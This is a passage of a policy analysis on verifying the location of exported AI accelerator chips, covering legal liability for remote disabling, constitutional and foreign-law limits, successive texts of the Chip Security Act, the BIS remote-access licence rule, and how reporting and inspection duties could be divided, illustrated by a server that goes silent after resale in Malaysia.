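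In a more recent case, an honest mistake disabled computers on a large scale. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and claimed more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which could get around such a limit. The early ruling did not decide liability, but it suggests that a damages cap may not protect vendors who send a disabling command without proper testing.

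**Computer misuse law** may also apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and it counts loss of availability as damage. A stop command closely fits that description, so the case would depend on whether the owner had authorised it. The Act is harder to apply to a lapsing licence, because nobody sends anything when the chip stops. The owner could argue that the vendor sent the harmful code when it supplied the firmware, but the Act bars civil suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. Apple faced claims under the Act after its updates slowed older iPhones, and in 2020 it agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle the litigation, without admitting wrongdoing.

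**Product liability** mainly protects people who are physically hurt. If a patient died because a scan went unread, the family might sue both the hospital and the vendor, but would have to show that the shutdown caused the death. The cloud company would have a much weaker claim. Under the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), which most American states follow in some form, a business can't use product liability to recover purely financial losses from a product that failed to work.

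The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold the manufacturer responsible for defects in later updates. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work, so the injured patient could claim but the hospital and the cloud company could not. The vendor could not exclude its liability to the patient by contract. Nobody has tested whether a chip is "defective" if it stops because an enforcement function worked as designed on bad information, but a claimant would argue that people are entitled to expect a hospital's computer not to switch itself off.

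### Obeying a government order

If a vendor disabled chips on government orders, its immunity from lawsuits would depend on the statute behind the order. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for complying with orders made under it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, protects people who act under it in good faith. The Export Control Reform Act has no comparable clause. If BIS ordered shutdowns under that Act, vendors would have to fight each lawsuit with general defences unless Congress added such a clause.

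In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A vendor that built a stop function to BIS's specifications could argue by analogy for the same protection. But the helicopter was for the government's own use, whereas the vendor would be selling its chips to private customers.

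If the vendor has immunity, a hospital whose chips are wrongly disabled could have no one to claim from. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised law-enforcement and intelligence activity, and the government can't usually be sued for damages unless it has consented. A statute that grants immunity should therefore include a compensation fund for innocent owners. The fund would cost little if shutdowns were rare and accurate, so high costs would be good evidence that shutdowns were frequent or inaccurate.

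### Limits on what Washington can order

No US court has considered a government order to disable exported chips. Such an order would raise three issues: whether export law authorises it, what legal process the owner is due, and whether the government must compensate the owner.

The Export Control Reform Act gives the Commerce Department power to "require measures for compliance", monitor shipments, and detain or seize controlled items. The first two powers support a location check fairly well, at least for new exports. The third may not cover switching a chip off, because the Act regulates exports, re-exports and transfers, and an owner who runs a chip in the approved building is doing none of these. The government could still argue that disabling a chip is a remote form of seizure. However, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for agency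 actions of great economic and political importance, and a power to halt data centres around the world would probably need such authority.

A stop command requires the government to make a vendor act against the chip's owner, whereas with a lapsing licence the government only has to forbid the vendor to renew it. That is much closer to the existing ban on servicing diverted items. BIS can already issue a temporary denial order that cuts a company off from US exports for up to 180 days without hearing from it first. A vendor that withheld renewals from such a company would arguably be doing no more than the order already requires. BIS would still need authority to make vendors build the licensing function.

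The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from depriving a person of property "without due process of law". In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned American company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its interest in several wind farms, even though the president had cited national security. An American cloud company whose chips the government wanted to disable could rely on that ruling. The government would cite *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without a prior hearing because the owner could have sailed it away.

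Smuggled servers, like the yacht, can be moved before a hearing, so a court might accept an emergency shutdown if a hearing followed promptly. It would be much less likely to accept a purely automatic shutdown. Courts weigh the owner's interest, the government's interest and the risk of error, and that risk is high in a system where a third of alerts are false. It would be much lower if an inspector had visited first or the owner had refused a visit.

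A foreign owner may have no due process rights. The Supreme Court stated in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory do not have rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian company with no American property or office would therefore probably lose a due process claim, even if the shutdown was unfair. Ordinary administrative law would not help much, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from judicial review under it. Unless Congress gives them a right of appeal, the owners most likely to be affected by a mistake will have the least protection in American courts.

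The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this covers personal property, in that case raisins. An owner could argue that permanently disabling an accelerator is also a taking. The best precedent for the government is *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008). Prosecutors had seized an innocent company's medicines as evidence and held them until they were nearly worthless. A federal appeals court denied the company compensation because the government was enforcing criminal law. The owner of a wrongly disabled chip would be in much the same position.

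An owner who bought a chip before any disabling rule existed would have a stronger claim than one who accepted the rule as a condition of purchase. Location also matters. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), the same appeals court considered a claim by an Uzbek woman whose cafeteria local authorities had demolished, allegedly at the US embassy's request. It rejected the claim because she lacked substantial connections with the United States. Courts have not decided whether buying American chips creates enough of a connection.

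A location check raises few of these difficulties, since the owner keeps the chip and can go on using it.

### Conflicts with foreign law

An order that is lawful in the US may be unlawful in the country where the chip is located. European data protection law is a smaller obstacle than vendors sometimes suggest, because it covers information about people, and a chip's signed reply normally contains none. Account names or network addresses that identify an individual would be covered, so a verifier should leave them out. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' access even to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. A neocloud in Frankfurt that sent location reports for a BIS audit might have to consider this requirement, though it is mainly meant to protect customers' data.

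European cybersecurity law matters more for remote disabling. Under the NIS2 Directive, data-centre and cloud companies must manage risks from their suppliers, which clearly include a supplier's ability to switch off their machines. The Cyber Resilience Act will require most digital products sold in the EU from December 2027 to protect the availability of their essential functions. No regulator has yet had to decide whether a stop function meets this requirement, but one could find that it fails if a foreign party holds the key, or that a well-protected one passes. Vendors already have to warn the authorities within 24 hours when they learn that someone is exploiting a flaw in their products, and this duty would cover a stolen stop key.

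The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with a specific list of US sanctions, chiefly those on Cuba and Iran. The list does not include chip controls.

In China, enforcing US export controls conflicts directly with local law. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped implement the US measures could be breaking that law. The owner of a smuggled accelerator in Shenzhen could make the same argument in court if the vendor disabled it. Owning the chip isn't unlawful in China merely because it was exported in breach of US law.

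Even a location report could expose a vendor to liability in China. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A vendor that reads a delay measured from a landmark in Singapore has a better defence than one that downloads logs from a server in Shenzhen, because it created the measurement outside China. No published ruling applies either law to an AI chip, but a vendor with staff and assets in China still has to take the risk seriously, since American courts rarely excuse a company from US law because a foreign government forbids compliance.

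Other countries' laws can support US enforcement. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of American high-performance AI chips. A smuggler who ships servers from Penang to China without a permit now breaks Malaysian law as well as the EAR, and Malaysian officials can stop the shipment at the port.

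## How duties could be divided among vendors, governments and customers

Malaysian customs officers can stop a smuggled server at the port only if someone has noticed it is missing and told them. Vendors, BIS and data-centre operators could each do some of this noticing and reporting, and much of the dispute over "tracking" is about who does which part.

### Seven duties

A system for checking where chips are involves seven separate jobs:

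1. Build the mechanism.
2. Run it, by operating the landmark servers and challenging the chips.
3. Keep the register of who holds each chip and where it may be.
4. Report chips that fail a check.
5. Investigate the failures.
6. Decide on sanctions.
7. Pay for the other six.

The right party for a duty already has the information it needs, can act easily, gains nothing by doing the job badly, and is accountable for its mistakes. Few candidates meet all four conditions. A data-centre operator knows better than anyone where its servers are and could report a missing one by email, but it may have sold the server to a smuggler and so have a reason not to report it.

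The vendor is the obvious party to build the mechanism, because its chips run only firmware it has signed. A foundry fabricates the circuits but doesn't write the firmware, and a server maker could at most install the software before delivery. The vendor also writes the code once for a very large number of chips, so the cost per chip is small. But the vendor has a conflict of interest, since a weak mechanism annoys fewer customers than a strong one, so someone else should test the result.

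No single party has all the information for the register. The vendor knows which chips it made, the server maker knows which server they went into, and BIS knows the destination on the licence application. After a resale, perhaps only the buyer and seller know who has the machine, so each seller has to report its own sales. BIS is the natural choice to keep the register because it grants the permissions recorded there. It can give whoever runs the landmarks a shorter list with only each chip's public key and permitted region, which is all they need. A thief who copied that list would not learn which company or building had the chips.

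Whoever runs the landmarks sees a missed check first and can report it with almost no effort. The machine's operator can better explain the missed check, because the operator knows whether the machine is away for repair. If the law gives both a general duty to report, each may assume the other has done so.

An investigator needs the right to enter a building. A vendor can get that right by contract from its own customers, and Malaysian officials have it under Malaysian law. BIS has no police powers in Malaysia and needs the operator's consent or help from local authorities. Local officials may have a conflict of interest too, if their government is trying to attract the data-centre industry.

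Governments should be responsible for sanctions. A vendor may stop selling to a customer it distrusts, but it has reasons to be lenient with a large buyer, and nobody can appeal against its decision. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has to work within a statute and can penalize companies that have no contract with the vendor.

Taxpayers would fund BIS's extra staff. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) does not count security mechanisms that BIS attaches to an export licence as a mandate on business, because no company is entitled to a licence. Companies that need no licence would have to supply information on request, which CBO expects to cost them less than $214 million a year in total. Exporters would therefore pay for most mechanisms and pass on what they could to buyers. The cost per chip could be small. For example, a landmark network that cost $20 million a year to run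 and covered a million chips would cost $20 per chip each year.

The cost of false alarms is harder to divide fairly. The party that could have prevented the alarm should pay for the resulting visit, whether that is an operator that forgot to record a repair or the company whose landmark broke down. If operators paid for every visit, landmark companies would have little reason to fix faulty landmarks.

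### Three texts of the Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported advanced chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a much-revised version in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

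| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What satisfies it | Location verification | Site audits, company attestations, pings or other methods | The same |
| Reporting duty | Required | Required | Optional |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | A check that fails to rule out diversion to a country of concern | The same, if Commerce imposes the duty |
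| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling the chip | No exclusion | Required mechanisms must not affect the chip's functions | The act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing |

The committee's text is much less about chips than its title suggests, because an exporter could comply through "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, without any new software. An American company could instead attest that it has continuous, secure control of its chips. The shift away from chip-based checks came early, since a July 2025 draft held by the House Rules Committee already listed audits and certifications as mechanisms. Audits and attestations are fairly safe where the operator is a large American cloud company with a reputation to lose.

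Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an audit can be "periodic" without being a surprise, which gives an operator time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro indictment show how far a determined seller might go. The Commerce Department could address it without new legislation, since the word "periodic" allows it to require random dates.

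The new trigger for reports is an improvement. Under the 2025 text, a licence holder had to report only if it obtained "credible information" of a problem, so a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. Under the March text, a company must report if it fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern, once it has had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

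However, the March and June texts cover fewer kinds of diversion than the 2025 text. "Countries of concern" are those under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce names. The 2025 text would also have required a report if a chip stayed in the intended country but reached the wrong user. If a distributor sold servers to a local front company, the 2025 text would have required a report at that point, while the newer texts might not require one until the servers left for China.

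The later texts also leave open who has to report. In 2025 the duty fell on whoever held the export licence or other authorisation. Under the June version, Commerce must ask the public which "categories of persons" the duty should cover, and then "may" impose the duty on them. The register is optional in all three texts, but the June version would let Commerce demand the necessary information from many more companies, including chip designers, distributors and firms that provide physical security. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. It would be useful even before a treaty, because a check on a chip's location means little without a record of where the chip should be.

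Commerce would thus have wide discretion under the June text. Because the requirements may vary by region and company, the commerce secretary could require weekly pings in South-East Asia, annual audits in Europe and prompt reports from everyone. The secretary could instead accept a yearly attestation and create neither a register nor a reporting duty. The secretary could also waive the requirements entirely, on grounds that include an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative case. This waiver addresses the vendors' fear of losing sales to foreign chips that have no such mechanism. To use it, the government would have to produce figures on those lost sales, which the trade associations have not done.

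Other clauses in the June amendment limit what vendors would have to do. Commerce could not use the act to demand location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or to regulate chips inside the United States. Foundries would have no duties under the act unless they also designed the chips. Commerce would have to explain how companies could comply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. This might ease some of the legal conflicts in Europe, though probably not in China.

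### The kill-switch clause and the bill's status

The bill's 2025 text contained no protection against remote disabling. It directed Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and to require any additional mechanisms it found appropriate. In March 2026, the day before the committee vote, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, told legislators that the bill now included a clause to keep required mechanisms from affecting the chips' functionality.

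The June text contains the clause on kill switches and geofencing that the bill's supporters cite. It also excludes mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip and drops both studies that had alarmed vendors. But Commerce would still have to assess any other method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and could revisit the subject through that assessment. A separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The exclusion would therefore help vendors mainly in court, as evidence that Congress had considered such a power and chosen not to grant it in this bill.

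The stand-alone House bill has not moved past committee, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters turned to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. By mid-July, a Senate package of amendments was due to include the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China, according to an article that Senator Jim Banks' office reproduced as *Tech* (2026). The administration had not yet taken a public position on either act.

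On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill text negotiated by the two chambers, which includes the Chip Security Act. On 9 December the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

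Its inclusion does not show that the kill-switch clause survived. The clause was in the June amendment, but negotiators can change any provision, and the reporting duty had already gone from mandatory to optional between March and June. Vendors and buyers should treat the protection as unconfirmed until they check the final wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

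If the June deadlines remained unchanged and the president signed the bill in mid-December, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by July 2027, propose rules by September and issue final rules by December. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

### The licence rule already in force

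BIS has moved faster than Congress on duties that apply after chips are sold. Until November 2026, it did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

The rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this exception. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance to certain foreign companies. These have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Total processing performance is a measure of speed, added up across all the chips involved. Each H200 has about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s,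 or 95 eight-chip servers.

A data centre can cross the threshold long after it buys the chips. Suppose a neocloud rents 500 H200s to a Chinese company, a total of 7.9 million. If the tenant asks for another 300, the total becomes 12.6 million and the neocloud needs a licence to provide them. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original export. The operator can't avoid the requirement by splitting the work between sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, so 400 chips in Johor and 400 in Jakarta could together exceed the threshold.

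Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold may change.

This rule gives the operator a duty that no vendor could perform, since only the operator knows who its tenants are. Operators and exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. But the operator also has the most to lose by reporting honestly what it finds. At $2 an hour each, 760 chips in constant use earn about $13 million a year, and a Chinese tenant can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. Someone other than the operator should therefore check a sample of the tenant records.

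The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Chips going to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the exporter or other sender files reports. A resale between two Malaysian companies now ordinarily needs US permission. The requirement closes some of the gap left by the Chip Security Act's focus on countries of concern. It also gives BIS much of the information for a register, because a licence application identifies the buyer and the destination.

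The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects foreign governments not to tolerate evasion. It says it will monitor countries that do and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status under the export rules. Malaysia therefore has another reason, besides enforcing its own permit law, to help with inspections. This pressure could produce cooperation, but it could also strengthen the case for buying Huawei's chips.

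It isn't clear how much of this BIS can police. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which leaves BIS to administer the large new programme they designed. The rule does not require location technology, so BIS will still depend heavily on what companies put in their applications.

### Who should run the checks

CSET recommends making one entity responsible for reporting, allowing flexible methods at first, and having a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers.

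The June text of the Chip Security Act allows flexible methods, so a company could pick whichever method is least likely to find anything. BIS could prevent this by specifying the result instead of the method, for example by requiring every company to be able to discover a missing server within 30 days. An annual audit would not meet that requirement, because a server that disappeared at a random time during the year would go unnoticed for six months on average, whereas a weekly ping would go unanswered within seven days. A company that preferred inspections could still use them, but it would have to inspect more often.

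Making one company responsible for the report prevents each company in the chain from leaving it to another, but deciding which company is harder. The vendor would be easiest for BIS to reach but often doesn't know about resales. The original exporter signed the licence application but may have no contact with the server two years later. The current operator knows the most but has the worst conflict of interest.

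The duty could instead pass from seller to buyer with the server. Each seller would stay responsible until its buyer had enrolled the server and BIS had recorded the transfer. A distributor would then have good reason to check that its customer was real and had installed the software, because the distributor would be responsible for any unexplained silence from the server before the transfer was recorded. CSET's idea would still hold, since only one company would be responsible at any moment.

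If the vendor ran the landmarks, the system could start quickly. Nvidia has the keys, the software and working servers, and it already requires neoclouds outside the United States to use them. The vendor would see every missed check, but it might lose the customers it reported. A data centre with both Nvidia and AMD chips would also need to use two systems. If a vendor wrongly reported a missing chip and BIS delayed the operator's next licence, the operator would probably have little recourse under a contract the vendor had drafted.

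A government-run system would remove the sales motive and give BIS the results directly, but it would make foreign buyers more suspicious because their machines would have to answer messages from a US agency every week. Staffing would also be a problem. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, about 1,000 missed the weekly check for innocent reasons. The ten extra employees in CBO's estimate would each have 100 of these cases to handle, on top of the licensing and rule-making that CBO assumed they would be hired to do.

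Having customers run the system would cost the least and best preserve confidentiality. Self-reports from a well-known American cloud company are useful evidence because the company keeps records, has auditors and risks its reputation if it lies. A shell company could submit a form that looks the same but is worth almost nothing as evidence. BIS could accept self-reporting from operators with a long record of accurate reports and require independent checks of new ones.

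A certified third party has no chips to sell and could serve every vendor's customers through one network. BIS could withdraw its certificate for poor work, and a contract could make it pay for errors it caused. It would still need public keys and software updates from vendors, so the law would have to require vendors to supply them. The companies that sell tracking services and lobbied for the Chip Security Act would be obvious candidates. They would have a commercial interest in frequent checks, whereas vendors benefit from infrequent ones.

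Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the checker. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

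Chip operators have much the same reason to prefer a lenient checker. BIS should therefore assign the third party rather than let the operator choose it, and pay it from a pool funded by a small fee on each exported chip. Paying a fixed amount for running the network, rather than an amount per alert, would also give the checker no reason to raise needless alarms. On these terms, CSET's proposal has the fewest conflicts of interest of the four. It would take longer to set up than a vendor-run system, so Nvidia's servers could run the checks in the meantime and send BIS a copy of each missed-check record.

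### A server that stops answering in Malaysia

Suppose an American server maker exports an eight-chip server to a distributor in Malaysia under a BIS licence. With BIS's permission, the distributor sells it to a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur. The neocloud enrols the server, runs it for a year and then sells it to a company in Johor. A week later the server stops responding.

Under the arrangements in place in early December 2026, Nvidia might be the first to notice, through the software it requires neoclouds to run. It would see only that a machine had stopped reporting. The company in Johor may not be a neocloud and has no contract with Nvidia, so it does not have to reinstall the software. Nvidia could ask the neocloud for an explanation, but no general rule requires it to tell BIS.

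The neocloud should have obtained a licence before the resale, unless the buyer belonged to an American group. If it obtained one, BIS knows where the server should be. If it needed a licence and resold the server without one, it has broken US rules even if the server never leaves Johor, so it has a strong reason not to report the resale. BIS could ask for an inspection if it learned of the problem, but nobody has a clear duty to inform it.

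The outcome would depend on who ran the system:

| Who runs it | Who notices | Who must report | Who inspects | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Vendor, within days | Vendor, if the law requires it | Vendor's staff, if the new owner agrees | Vendor, then its customers |
| Government | BIS, within days | Nobody, because BIS already knows | Malaysian officials, at BIS's request | Taxpayers |
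| Customer | Neocloud, if it checks what happened after the sale | Neocloud, about its own resale | An auditor, at the next scheduled visit | Neocloud |
| Certified third party | Third party, within days | Neocloud, until the new owner enrols | An independent inspector or Malaysian officials | The pool, then whoever caused the failure |

In the third-party version, the neocloud remains responsible because BIS has not recorded a transfer. The third party alerts the neocloud and sends BIS a copy, so the neocloud can't hide the alert from BIS. The neocloud then has ten days to explain. If it shows it had a licence for the sale, and the new owner enrols the server and passes a check, BIS can close the case without a visit. Protecting companies that report promptly would encourage the neocloud to admit an honest paperwork mistake.

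If no satisfactory answer comes, an inspector goes to Johor. If the inspector finds the server running behind a firewall that blocks the landmark's messages, the new owner pays for the visit and changes the settings, while BIS decides what to do about any unlicensed resale. If the owner's network was working and a landmark had failed, the third party pays instead.

If the inspector finds an empty rack, BIS can cut the neocloud off from American exports while it investigates, and Malaysian officials can find out whether anyone shipped the server abroad without a permit. The server maker and distributor probably broke no rule if they sold the server lawfully and had no warning, but they must now resolve the red flag against both later owners before selling to either again.

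With a weekly check, ten days for an explanation and two weeks to arrange a visit, BIS would have an answer about a month after the server stopped responding. That is too slow to intercept a single server at the port, but it is fast enough to block the neocloud's next order and much faster than an annual audit.

The size of the loss also affects who has to act. If companies had to report only when 50 chips were missing from one site, they would not have to report this server, which has eight. A dishonest neocloud could sell six servers at a time, or 48 chips, and stay below the limit. A threshold would still spare BIS thousands of reports about broken cables, but it should apply only to machines whose owner has not changed. Companies should have to report any resale without a recorded buyer, even of a single server.
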